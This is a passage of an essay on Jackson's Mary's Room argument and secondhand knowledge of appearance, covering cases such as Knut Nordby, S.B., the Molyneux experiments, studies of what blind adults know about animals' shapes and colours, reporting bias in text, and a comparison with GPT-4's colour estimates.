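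The 1982 paper also puts ordinary people in Mary's position. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. Given a batch of ripe tomatoes, he sorts them into two groups, and if someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded, he makes the same two groups again once the blindfold is off. Scientists might find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain, and a colleague with the right instrument could presumably sort the tomatoes as well as he does. Jackson thinks we would still not know what the extra colour is like. If surgeons could then give everybody eyes like Fred's, people would look forward to finding out.

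### What she gains

Most philosophers who reject Jackson's conclusion accept that something changes for Mary when she first sees red. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that she gains new abilities rather than new facts. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it the next time. Similarly, someone could know every fact about cycling and still have to learn to ride.

Jackson replied with a story in which Mary has once heard a lecture on whether we can know anything about other minds. When she sees a tomato, she thinks she now knows what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Jackson argued that she must be worrying about a fact, because her abilities stay the same while she worries, though he admitted that this was no proof.

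Earl Conee raises another objection with an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*. Martha is very good at visualising a shade between two she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy and fire red, both of which she knows. She now has the ability to imagine cherry red, but Conee says she doesn't know what it is like until she uses that ability. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* adds that people need to know what an experience is like before they can acquire the abilities in question, so that knowledge can't consist of those abilities.

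Conee's view is that Mary gains acquaintance, in roughly Russell's sense. She could know every truth about the redness of experiences without being acquainted with it, and the most direct way to become acquainted with a quality is to experience it. On this view she learns no new fact, much as someone who has read every biography of a politician may learn no new fact by shaking the politician's hand. Critics reply that a physicalist still has to explain why having an experience should be the most direct way to know one physical property when it isn't for any other.

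The most common reply among physicalists is that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept. Similarly, someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, even though both are Venus and there is only one fact to know. Brian Loar argued that seeing red gives Mary a new concept, which is the ability to recognise experiences of that kind while having them. When she now thinks "so seeing tomatoes is like *this*", her thought is true because of a brain process that she had known for years by its scientific name.

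The comparison raises a problem because the two names of Venus are tied to different features, being visible in the morning and being visible in the evening. If "this" and the scientific name also pick out the experience by two different features, one of those features seems to be what physicalism leaves out. Loar answered that the new concept refers to the experience directly, without relying on any further feature. Derek Ball and Michael Tye doubt that the concept is new. They think Mary already had it in the room because she belonged to a community that used it, just as Putnam had the concept of an elm. Torin Alter responds that having a concept through one's community differs from mastering it, and that Mary masters it only when she leaves the room.

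Daniel Dennett says that Mary learns nothing when she first sees colour. In his version of the story, her captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. She notices at once that it is the wrong colour, because she has already worked out how yellow and blue objects would each affect her, down to the thoughts she would have. Most people don't share Dennett's intuition. In a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 82% of respondents thought that Mary would not know what seeing red is like while she was still in the room. But Dennett argues that people imagine someone who knows a great deal about the brain, when the story calls for someone who knows everything, and a survey can't show whether respondents imagined the right person. Even if Mary did spot the trick, she might still have learned something,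 since she might form a concept of blue on seeing the banana and name the colour a moment later.

Jackson eventually gave up the argument and wrote of having "capitulated" to the physicalists. *Postscript on Qualia* starts from how people come to know what red is like. When Mary sees a red tomato, light from it affects her eyes and brain and leaves a memory trace, and every step has a physical explanation. Jackson proposes as a rough maxim that we shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Since purely physical causes gave Mary her new knowledge, she has no good reason to think it concerns anything non-physical.

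Jackson attributes the strong feeling that Mary learns something extra to the speed of sensory experience. Finding out a complicated relational fact, such as whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, normally means collecting information from many places. Sensory experience gives us facts of this kind instantly, so they seem to be simple facts about something that physics has missed.

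Jackson also came to think it had always been a mistake to say that only someone who has seen red can know what seeing it is like, because a false memory trace would be enough. If so, a surgeon who could create that trace in Mary's brain could give her the knowledge without showing her anything red. Reading fails to produce the trace because of how human brains respond to print, not because of anything about red itself.

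### Questions Mary could get wrong

None of these views changes how many questions Mary answers correctly in an ordinary examination. Suppose she sits a thousand written questions on colour the day before she leaves, and a thousand more a week later. If the physical facts settle every answer, she gets full marks both times, whether she has meanwhile gained a skill, an acquaintance, a concept or a non-physical fact. So someone might be perfectly reliable about colour and still lack whatever it is that Mary lacks. (If Dennett is right, full marks and knowing what red is like can't come apart in this way, because anyone who really knew enough for the one would have the other.)

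Jackson stipulated that Mary learns every physical fact from lectures and books, so her story is no evidence that a real person could come close to doing so. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could learn them all this way, even in principle. Alter points out that the argument requires that Mary can learn every physical fact from words and diagrams, and says that nobody has established this.

Her marks could also fall if the examiners used samples as well as words. Suppose that on her first day out they show her a red card and a green card of equal lightness and ask which is red. She can see that the cards differ, and she knows everything about the wavelengths that red and green cards reflect, but she has no instrument to measure them. A guess has a 50% chance of being right. If they ask her to name red, green, blue and yellow slides, there are 24 ways to assign the four names, so a guess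 has about a 4% chance of getting them all right.

She could use what she knows to work out which colour is which, though. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and she has known light from dark all her life, so she could probably name those two slides straight away. She could tell the red card from the green one by waiting until evening. In dim light the eye relies on its rods, which hardly respond to long wavelengths, so the red card darkens first. Philosophers such as C. L. Hardin have argued that Mary's knowledge would let her recognise the colours when she first saw them. Even if it didn't, she would be unlikely to repeat a mistake once someone told her which card was red.

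The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin describes Marianna, who leaves the black-and-white room in two stages. She first moves to a house with abstract paintings and arbitrarily coloured furniture, but no bananas and no view of the sky. There she looks at four coloured slides and wonders which one shows the colour other people see when they look at a cloudless sky. She may well pick the red one. In the room she had learned from other people that the sky looks blue to them. She still believes this, correctly, but now she also falsely believes that it looks to them like the red slide. Her brief contact with colour made this kind of mistake possible, because until she had seen red she couldn't wonder whether the sky looked like that. She could correct it just by looking out of a window at the sky.

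### Nordby and Barry

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist, spent his life in something like Mary's position. He had no measurable colour receptor function and saw the world in black, white and grey, with red as a very dark grey. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, he writes that neither his thorough theoretical knowledge of the physics of colours and the physiology of colour receptors nor his knowledge of what painters had used colours to mean helped him understand "the true nature of colours".

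Jackson's second premise would lead us to expect this, though Nordby's knowledge was far from complete, and he had to describe the lack of something he had never had. The evidence about recognition is firmer. Two colleagues, Bjørn and Ulf Stabell, were measuring Nordby's sensitivity to light of different wavelengths when he began to suspect that he could tell the hues apart, because the optics made some seem nearer than others. They tested this on the spot. Nordby could try any ploy he liked, and the Stabells would counter it with sham or unexpected changes of hue. By the end of the day he had done no better than chance.

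Outside the laboratory he did much better. As a child he memorised the colours of his own clothes so that people would stop quizzing him, and learned which colours things usually are. Glass that looked very dark to him was generally cobalt blue, and slightly lighter glass was bottle green. At his first school the vowels on the alphabet cards were red and the consonants black, and he could see no difference until one autumn morning, when the electric lights were on and the vowels looked dark grey. At about 14 he looked at a tablecloth through a red plastic salad bowl and saw its pattern turn nearly white. He could sometimes read the hidden numbers on colour vision test plates by tilting them until some inks looked glossier than others. A few other people with his condition did the same and thought it meant they had some colour vision, but they could no longer read the numbers when he covered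 the plate with a glossy transparent sheet.

Nordby's methods gave him true answers, but only under certain conditions. He knew that red is the top traffic light, but in full sun he often couldn't see which light was on, so he followed the other pedestrians, and some of them crossed on red. He might never have made a mistake about colour if he had discussed it only by letter. When he was five, he recited a picture book from memory and turned the pages at the right moments. He nearly convinced his parents that he could read, but then he turned two pages at once and kept reciting.

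Susan Barry, a neuroscientist at Mount Holyoke College in Massachusetts, had, like Mary, read about a kind of vision she lacked, and she eventually gained it. Most people's brains compute depth partly from the small differences between what the two eyes see, but hers did not. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2006), she began to suspect this when a professor described kittens that had permanently lost the ability. She later told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she didn't think she was missing much, and he asked whether she could imagine seeing with two eyes. As Sacks told Web of Stories, she said she thought she could, because she was a professor of neurobiology and had read the classic research papers.

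She then took up eye exercises and began to see in stereo, at the age of 48 according to Lehrer's *From 2-D to 3-D Sight*. Nine years after the conversation, she wrote to Sacks that she had been wrong. According to an account from Mount Holyoke College, she now saw the volumes of space between objects and realised she could not have imagined this.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Barry had to correct any of her neurobiology. Her mistake was to overestimate how much her reading allowed her to imagine, and she had nothing to check that estimate against until her vision changed. This is weak evidence, though, because by the college's account she had answered Sacks without much thought, and nobody wrote down at the time what she expected depth to look like. Jackson would also distinguish her case from Mary's, since he claimed only that Mary did not know what seeing red was like, not that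 she could not imagine it.

### A man who drew an elephant first

Gregory and Wallace (1963), in *Recovery from Early Blindness*, describe a real case similar to Mary's. S.B. lost his sight at about ten months and regained it some fifty years later, when a surgeon gave him new corneas. By then he had learned a great deal by touch and from what other people told him. Gregory and Wallace learned of him from a newspaper, which reported that he had been blind from birth and had recovered immediately. The surgeon wrote to them that S.B. had recognised faces at once. But S.B. told them that the first face he saw was a blur, and that he probably wouldn't have known it was a face without hearing a voice come from it.

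When Gregory and Wallace first saw him, 48 days after the first operation, he could name almost any object in the room. He could also tell the time from a wall clock, which surprised them until he took out a watch with no glass and showed how he had always read it with his fingers. He recognised capital letters, which the blind school had taught him on wooden blocks, but not lower-case letters, which it hadn't taught. Gregory and Wallace learned to watch for clever guesses. He named a magazine correctly after recognising only the first two letters of its title, but couldn't interpret the picture on it.

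Before taking him to London Zoo, Gregory and Wallace asked him to draw an elephant as he imagined one. The drawing was very poor, but they report that he recognised a real elephant later that day and showed no surprise. An encyclopedia entry, *blindness, recovery from*, adds that he said it looked much as he had expected. He also identified the giraffe, the monkey, the lion, the snakes and the giant tortoises, but not the bears, seals, rhinoceros, hippopotamus, crocodiles or gazelle. He seemed to know the first tiger, but its cage was next to the lion's and its stripes surprised him. He failed to recognise another tiger several cages later.

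This is better evidence that S.B. could recognise things than that he knew in advance how they would look. He had hardly ever drawn anything, so a bad drawing is weak evidence of what he had in mind. His calm is weak evidence too, because he disliked being surprised and disliked letting people see his mistakes. A short description of an elephant's trunk or a giraffe's neck is also enough to identify the animal, so he could have got both right while most of what he imagined was wrong. Descriptions didn't always help so much, though, as he failed to recognise the rhinoceros.

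He made one mistake that matches what Young expects of the spaceship reader. About three days after the operation he saw a crescent moon and was surprised at its shape. He knew that the full moon is round and had heard people speak of a quarter moon, so he had expected it to look like a quarter of a cake. Both pieces of information were correct, and his conclusion was sensible. It was the only clear mistake of this sort that anybody reported, and Gregory and Wallace thought it might be significant that he could never have touched the moon.

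Touch continued to shape what he could do with his eyes. In the Science Museum he stood in front of a lathe, a machine he would have liked to use, and could name nothing on it except perhaps a handle. An attendant opened the case. He ran his hands over the machine with his eyes shut, stepped back and said, "Now that I've felt it I can see." Then he named many of the parts. Gregory and Wallace also found the influence of touch in his drawings of buses. He gave the first bus spoked wheels, like those of the carts he had handled, although he knew that buses didn't have them. Even a year later he left out the front of the bus, which a blind man would never have stood close enough to feel.

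### Shapes known by touch

In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know which was which by sight alone when first able to see. S.B.'s case can't settle this, because he had seen as a baby and Gregory and Wallace first met him seven weeks after his sight was restored. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues published a test on five children and teenagers in India, aged 8 to 17. Four were born with dense cataracts in both eyes, and the fifth had clouded corneas. Before treatment, none could make out shapes.

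The experimenters used 20 pairs of simple toy blocks, large enough for children with weak eyesight to see clearly, on a plain white background. Within two days of the operation, each child felt or saw one block and then tried to pick it out from a pair. When the children felt both the sample and the pair, they were right 98% of the time on average. When they saw both, they were right 92% of the time, so they could tell the shapes apart by sight. When they felt the sample and then tried to pick it out by sight, they averaged 58%, and no child did reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing.

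Three of the children repeated the crossover test with new shapes, one after five days, one after a week and one after about four and a half months. They had no training in between, only everyday experience of seeing. They now chose correctly about 80% of the time, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*.

The answer to Molyneux's question seems to be no when people first gain sight, but yes about a week later. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* recounts an objection to the initial "no" by the philosopher John Schwenkler, who thinks the children may have matched one seen block to another by simple features, such as the number of visible lines, without yet seeing either as a solid shape. In that case they failed to match touch to sight because their vision was still poor, and the test doesn't show whether people use the same notion of shape for both senses.

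Maimon, Netzer and colleagues ran a similar test in Ethiopia (*Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, 2023). Four or five days after surgery, two boys born with cataracts in both eyes each matched shapes they had felt to shapes they saw in nine trials out of ten. Someone guessing would do that well about 1% of the time. The result agrees with Held's finding that the ability comes quickly, but it can't show whether the boys had it on the first day. A third boy, blind from birth in only one eye, got six out of ten. That is hard to explain if experience of seeing is what matters, because he had far more of it than the other two.

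Experiments with animals can be better controlled. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and kept them for a day with either smooth or bumpy objects. When the chicks first saw light, those that had felt smooth objects went to the smooth one significantly more often than those that had felt bumpy ones. So, at least for texture, chicks can transfer some information from touch to sight without any previous visual experience.

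The children in India had held the blocks, which is closer contact than any reader has with a beech. They mostly lacked practice at seeing, and two of them improved greatly within a week. The spaceship reader has had working eyes since birth and has watched films of trees for years, so a failure to recognise an elm on the first morning in a wood would need a different explanation.

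## What people born blind know about how animals look

People born blind who never gained sight, as S.B. did, are the nearest human counterpart to the spaceship reader. They learn how a zebra looks from what other people say and write, or from their own reasoning, and they can't check it by looking. Unlike the reader, they have had no films or photographs to study, but they have handled many of the things they talk about.

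John Locke, to whom Molyneux put his question, held that no amount of explanation would get a blind person to understand light and colour. Someone who had heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat it correctly and still suppose that "yellow" described how a marigold feels. But Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, because they already had experience of shapes through touch.

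Blind people don't seem to make the mistake about marigolds. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that only physical things have colours, not ideas, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. She also knew that milk is white and that her dog was golden. Blind adults generally know that red is more like orange than like blue. It was less clear how detailed this knowledge is and how blind people learn it.

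### Thirty animals on cards

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared two explanations of how blind people know what animals look like. One is that they remember descriptions they have heard, such as "elephants are grey", in which case they should know most about the features that sighted people find easy to describe. The other is that they infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can conclude that it has feathers and wings without ever hearing one described. If blind people rely on such inferences, they should do best on features that go with an animal's kind, however hard those features are to describe.

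The researchers tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and schooling. They tested the blind adults at a National Federation of the Blind convention in Florida. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online, and their answers served as the standard for the ordering and odd-one-out tasks below. Everyone worked only from the animals' names, which were in Braille, in print or read aloud.

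In the ordering tasks, participants arranged 13 animals by size and 15 by height. The average orders for the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, but individuals differed much more. In the size task, a typical sighted participant put 81% of the animals in the same place as the online group did, compared with 50% for a typical blind participant. For height, the figures were 62% and 30%. This scoring is harsh, because a participant who wrongly puts the smallest animal last moves all the others by one place and gets zero. The blind participants mostly had the large differences right. Fifteen of the 20 put the elephant above the rhinoceros, as did 19 of the 20 sighted participants. But only the sighted participants consistently judged giraffes to be taller than elephants.

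Participants then sorted 30 animals into piles, first by body outline, then by skin texture and then by colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, Kim and colleagues calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile, and then correlated the blind group's shares with the sighted group's. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

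| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group compared with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| One sighted person compared with the other sighted people | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| One blind person compared with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How easily sighted people put it into words | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

When sorting by shape and texture, both groups kept sea animals apart from birds, and birds apart from four-legged land animals. The blind participants made fewer distinctions among the four-legged land animals. Only the sighted participants separated gorillas, bears, pandas and sloths from pigs and sheep by their outline. When sorting by colour, the sighted participants very consistently made a white pile with the polar bear, the sheep and the swan, a pink pile with the pig and the flamingo, and several others. The blind participants made no similar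 piles. More than 30% of them gave answers that the researchers could not tell from those of sighted people on each of the other features, but none did on colour.

The last row of the table is what makes this surprising. Kim and colleagues had asked the sighted participants to name their piles, and measured how far the names agreed with a formula called Simpson's diversity index. If *N* is the number of words that people used for the piles containing a given animal, and *n*ᵢ is how often they used the *i*th word, the index is

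*D* = Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

*D* is the chance that two words picked at random from the list are the same. If eight people call the swan's pile "white" and two call it "pale", then *D* is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.64. Colour averaged 0.47, because nearly everyone used the same one or two words. Shape averaged only 0.11, because people gave long labels such as "four legs" that fitted several of their piles equally well. Blind people knew shape best and colour worst, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned mainly from descriptions.

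### Furry hippos and scaly sharks

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. This works well for shape and texture, because birds have wings and most land mammals have four legs and fur. It works badly for colour, because related animals often differ in colour and unrelated ones often share it.

The blind participants' mistakes support this account better than their successes do. In the odd-one-out task, the researchers named three animals and asked which differed most from the other two in overall shape. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Given a wolf, a gorilla and a bear, most sighted participants chose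 the wolf and most blind participants chose the gorilla. Over the whole task, blind participants gave the standard answer 55% of the time and sighted participants 74%. Guessing would give 33%.

In another task, participants said whether an animal has skin, scales, feathers or fur. Ninety percent of the blind participants knew that pigeons have feathers. But half of them said that hippos have fur, 45% said that rhinos do and 30% said that elephants do. More than 95% of the sighted participants answered "skin" for each of these three animals. Someone who knows that hippos are mammals and that mammals generally have fur could wrongly infer that hippos have fur. S.B. made a similar mistake about the crescent moon.

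Inference probably misled the blind participants about colour too. Kim and colleagues compared each group's colour piles with how closely the animals are related by evolution. The sighted group's piles showed no relation to evolutionary closeness (a correlation of 0.03), but the blind group's showed a weak one (0.21). Some blind participants who didn't know the colours seem to have assumed that related animals would have similar colours. The evidence is thin, however, because everybody sorted by shape and by texture before sorting by colour, and participants who didn't know the colours might have repeated some of their earlier piles.

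These results complicate Young's view that a secondhand reader is safe when repeating the records and goes wrong when going beyond them. A blind person who says that flamingos are pink is almost certainly repeating what they were told, since little else about the bird suggests that colour. Yet the blind participants did worst on colour and best on shape, which they seem largely to have inferred. But Young's reader needs only to recall the line about flamingos, while the participants had ordinary memories and had never set out to learn the colours of 30 animals. Their trouble with colour shows that people may never pick up a fact that those around them know and could state in one word, not that stored facts are unreliable.

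Participants were good at inferring a feature when it goes with something they knew about the animal, and bad at it when it doesn't. They could not always tell which case they were in, because a rule that is right for sheep, horses and gorillas can be wrong for hippos with nothing to indicate the error.

Kim and colleagues could not rule out an explanation closer to Locke's, that blind people may find colour facts harder to remember, and not just harder to infer. Sighted people who hear that polar bears are white can connect the word to a memory of white things, whereas a blind person can connect it only to other words. "Round" doesn't have this problem, since blind people have felt round objects. One reason to doubt this explanation is that blind people learn a great deal about other things that only sight reveals, such as the difference between a flash and a glow.

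### What speakers leave out

Two groups of researchers wrote to the journal to object that Kim and colleagues had dismissed description too quickly. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan examined how much an algorithm could learn about animals from word statistics. They used programs that learn to predict which words surround a given word, and so assign similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. To find out whether such a program associated sharks with skin or with feathers, they checked whether the numbers for "skin" or "feathers" were closer to those for "shark".

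The programs had no mechanism for reasoning, but their measures of similarity between animals correlated significantly with how people had sorted the cards. Like the blind participants, the programs had learned much less about colour than about shape. Lewis and colleagues added that inferring how an animal looks from its kind requires knowledge of kinds, and found that the programs had learned much of that from text too.

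In *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied that they had never meant to reject language as a source. They doubted that blind people learn about lions by tracking how often "lion" appears in the same contexts as "fur". On every feature, the blind and sighted groups had more in common with each other than with the program, which also made mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. The program did best on shape, and Kim and colleagues thought this was because an animal's shape follows from its kind, which text conveys well.

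The goldfish example is good evidence that people don't learn as those programs did, but poor evidence about what text contains. If a program gets something right from text alone, the text must have contained the information, but a better program might still find information that another missed. Later models trained on far more text correctly name the colours of much more obscure animals than these.

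In the other letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) counted the colours mentioned with each of the 30 animals in a 750-million-word collection of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one. Speakers mentioned white elephants more often than grey ones, for example. Across all the animals, only 25% of colour mentions gave the typical colour. Sighted people can tell a researcher that elephants are grey, but they have no reason to say so in conversation, just as they rarely call a ball round. So blind people might be learning from descriptions after all, and know little about animals' colours because the descriptions rarely give the typical ones.

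This is an example of reporting bias, people's tendency to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious. It makes how often something appears in text differ from how often it occurs in the world. As an invented example, suppose that 999 in every 1,000 elephants are grey and one is white, and that speakers always mention the colour of a white elephant but mention the colour of a grey one only once in 2,000 times. If people talk about each of the 1,000 elephants once, they will produce one mention of white and, on average, about half a mention of grey. A reader who took these frequencies at face value would conclude that two in three elephants are white.

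More text of the same kind would not help, because it would contain the same two-to-one ratio. The reader needs to know what speakers leave out. A reader who knew that people mention a grey elephant's colour once in 2,000 times could count each mention as 2,000 grey elephants and get the right estimate. The spaceship reader's wildlife films need a similar correction.

Blind people seem to make a correction of this kind. In *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) re-examined the labels blind participants had given their colour piles. These varied more than sighted participants' labels, but still contained an animal's typical colour more often than its most popular untypical one. If the participants had only tracked which words go together, they would have said that elephants are white. Kim and colleagues also traced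 some of the odd pairings in the subtitles to black sheep, the Pink Panther, the Red Lion Hotel and a claim that hippos make pink milk. A listener who understands these phrases does not take them as reports of how animals usually look. "This crow is white" even suggests that most crows are not, because otherwise the speaker would have had little reason to say it.

Subtitles are also an extreme case. Film characters talk to people who can see what they see, whereas a children's book or an encyclopedia entry is quite likely to state that elephants are grey. Blind people read those too, so the 25% figure covers only one kind of record that reaches them. Even so, Ostarek and colleagues showed a real flaw in the original argument. It inferred how often people describe colour and shape from how easily they can describe them, but a feature that is easy to describe isn't necessarily described often.

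Ostarek and colleagues also accused Kim and colleagues of circular reasoning, because people must learn about kinds from verbal input before they can infer anything from them. That objection seems weaker, since somebody who has heard that ostriches are birds and that birds have feathers can infer that ostriches have feathers without being told. But the general statement about birds has to come from somewhere, and for a blind person that will often be a description. The two sides disagreed mainly about which part of the process to call primary, and Ostarek and colleagues themselves suspected that description and inference can't be separated.

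### Black polar bears

Kim, Bedny and two other colleagues followed up the question of colour in 2021. According to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, they asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people to name the usual colours of 54 things. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted participants did. The groups largely agreed when asked how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but not two books.

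The participants couldn't have memorised all of this, because the pattern also held for imaginary objects. The researchers described a remote island whose people used green gems called "Enly" for power and sprayed their homes with yellow devices called "Kanpas", then asked whether another gem or device would be the same colour. Blind and sighted participants again gave similar answers. They seem to share a rough theory that nature fixes the colours of gems and fruit, while makers choose the colours of manufactured things and keep to one colour where it serves a purpose.

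A blind person can reason well about colour and still get an animal's colour wrong. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who said that polar bears are black because black absorbs heat and would keep the animal warm. This explanation shows some grasp of what colour does, and it would have been a good guess about an animal nobody had described. (A polar bear's skin is black under the fur.) Bedny concluded, in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts, the reverse of what Locke's remark about marigolds would suggest.

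The participants' reliability therefore depended on the question, as it did for the spaceship reader and the forester. Blind participants gave the usual answer about half the time when asked for the colour of a banana, but they would probably answer as sighted people do if asked whether two bananas would match.

### How many colours a fairy-tale book has

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a language model to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects formed 30 pairs of similar shape. One object in each pair benefits from having many colours, such as a fairy-tale book or fruit candies, and the other doesn't, such as an instruction manual or mild painkillers. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is old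 by now but had been trained only on text.

The researchers used 40 of the sighted participants as a reference group. The other 19 sighted participants' estimates correlated with that group's average at 0.72, and the blind participants' estimates at 0.59. Both groups estimated more colours for the more colourful member of a pair, and to the same extent. Their estimates also correlated with other people's judgements of how useful it is for each object to have many colours (0.84 for the sighted, 0.82 for the blind).

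The two groups explained their answers differently. A sighted participant justified the number of colours in a fairy-tale book by recalling the books at home, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. The blind participants had apparently reasoned from the maker's purpose, and their answers came close to those of the sighted participants.

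GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of both blind and sighted participants at about 0.5. Hauptman and colleagues concluded that the model had learned something about colourfulness from text but did not fully match human performance. The comparison is less favourable to people than it looks, because the human figures of 0.72 and 0.59 compare individuals with an average over 40 people, in which personal quirks cancel out, while GPT-4's figure compares individuals with a single respondent.

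Another number in the paper allows a fairer comparison. Kendall's *W* measures how far a whole group agrees on a ranking, and for the 19 sighted participants it was 0.57. If *m* people rank the same items, the average correlation between two of them is

(*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

which here comes to (19 × 0.57 − 1) / 18, or about 0.55. So GPT-4 agreed with a typical sighted participant almost as well as another sighted participant would have. It did give some strange answers, and its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far above anything that either group of people suggested.

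Hauptman and colleagues also compared the differences within pairs, such as how many more colours a fairy-tale book has than a manual. These differences correlated at 0.51 between the blind and sighted groups, 0.60 between GPT-4 and the blind group, and 0.23 between GPT-4 and the sighted group. The order of these figures could easily be due to chance, because with 30 pairs the true value behind the 0.23 could be anywhere from slightly below zero to above 0.5. If the order is real, it might mean that learners who depend on language resemble each other more than they resemble people who can see.

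GPT-4's explanations reveal little about how it produced its numbers. When asked about instruction manuals, it answered that "most I've seen" have a base colour, a colour for accents and black text, although it had never seen one. It might have reasoned from the purpose of a manual, as the blind participants seem to have done, or reproduced what people write about manuals. Hauptman and colleagues leave this open. They note that smaller models sometimes make errors from reporting bias that blind people don't make, such as calling bananas green because writers mention a banana's colour mostly when it isn't yellow.

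### Animals without words

All these tasks used words, and someone might use the right words about an animal without knowing much about its shape. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 30 Turkish speakers who were blind from birth or early childhood and 30 sighted speakers to convey words by gesture alone. Participants heard each word over a video call and had six seconds to gesture. Some words named things people handle, such as a spoon, while others named large things, such as a bridge, or animals.

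Blind participants came up with gestures for fewer of the animals and large objects than sighted participants did. For things that people handle, the difference was too small to be sure of. Blind participants were also less likely to trace an outline in the air or imitate an animal's movements. Afterwards, some of them said the animals had been hard because they didn't know how certain ones moved.

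Counting gestures is an imperfect way to measure knowledge. Sighted people have watched others gesture all their lives, so part of the gap could come from practice. But practice wouldn't easily explain why the gap was wider for animals than for spoons. To show a spoon, sighted participants pretended to eat, while blind participants more often formed its hollow with their hands.

The participants then wrote down at least five typical features of each thing. The blind participants listed fewer perceptual features of animals than the sighted did. They mentioned colour and size less often, and sounds more often. They at most called things colourful, while a sighted person might write that a lion is yellow. For large objects such as bridges, they mentioned shape more often than the sighted did, though they traced fewer outlines. Mamus and colleagues suggest that knowing a verbal description of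 something's shape may differ from knowing its contours. The spaceship reader, who has watched films, should have less trouble with this, but a text-only model might have learned only the description.

Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024), in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, found a similar weakness when they asked blind and sighted people how alike two words are in meaning. Of the categories tested, the two groups agreed least about birds and mammals. Blind people also agreed less with one another about these animals than sighted people did, as one would expect if each had filled in the missing detail separately. Yet brain scans of both groups showed a region that responded more to the names of animals than to the names of places, so people do not need to have seen animals to treat them as a category of their own.

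### Touch, talk and the size of a cow

Blind people are much less isolated than an octopus tapping a cable or a text-only model, because they have stroked dogs and heard crows. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers how much people experience various things through each sense. The two groups gave vision similar ratings. The blind participants rated touch higher than the sighted did for instruments, food and household objects, but not for animals. Few people have touched a rhinoceros, so animals are a better test of secondhand knowledge than spoons, though still not a pure one.

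Blind people can also ask questions, and if they say that hippos are furry, a friend may well correct them. This is a form of Young's testing that relies on other people's sight, and a library can't provide it. According to Medical Xpress (2021), Bedny thinks that blind people learn about colour through casual conversation and reading, and she wants to work with children to find out when this happens.

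Kim and colleagues also warned that testing people on animals may understate what blind people know about appearance. People in industrial societies, sighted or not, know little about animals, and earlier work suggests that blind adults agree with sighted adults more about the colours of common fruit and vegetables than about those of animals. The blind participants were well educated and had come to a national convention, so they may not be typical of blind people.

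Finally, most of these studies scored answers by whether they matched those of sighted people, who can be wrong. In the 2019 study, 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as anyone might infer from knowing that a shark is a fish. Three-quarters of the sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inference worked better than looking on this question. The sighted participants, but not the blind ones, also consistently judged bears to be larger than cows, although a full-grown dairy cow usually weighs considerably more than a grizzly.

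## A sociologist who passed as a physicist

Blind people can ask sighted friends about what they have heard or read, but the reader on the spaceship has no forester to ask. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, thinks that such conversation can give someone almost everything except practical skill. His best-known evidence is his own experience with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars and similar events send out. He began interviewing them in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over coffee and dinner. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help to build their detectors.

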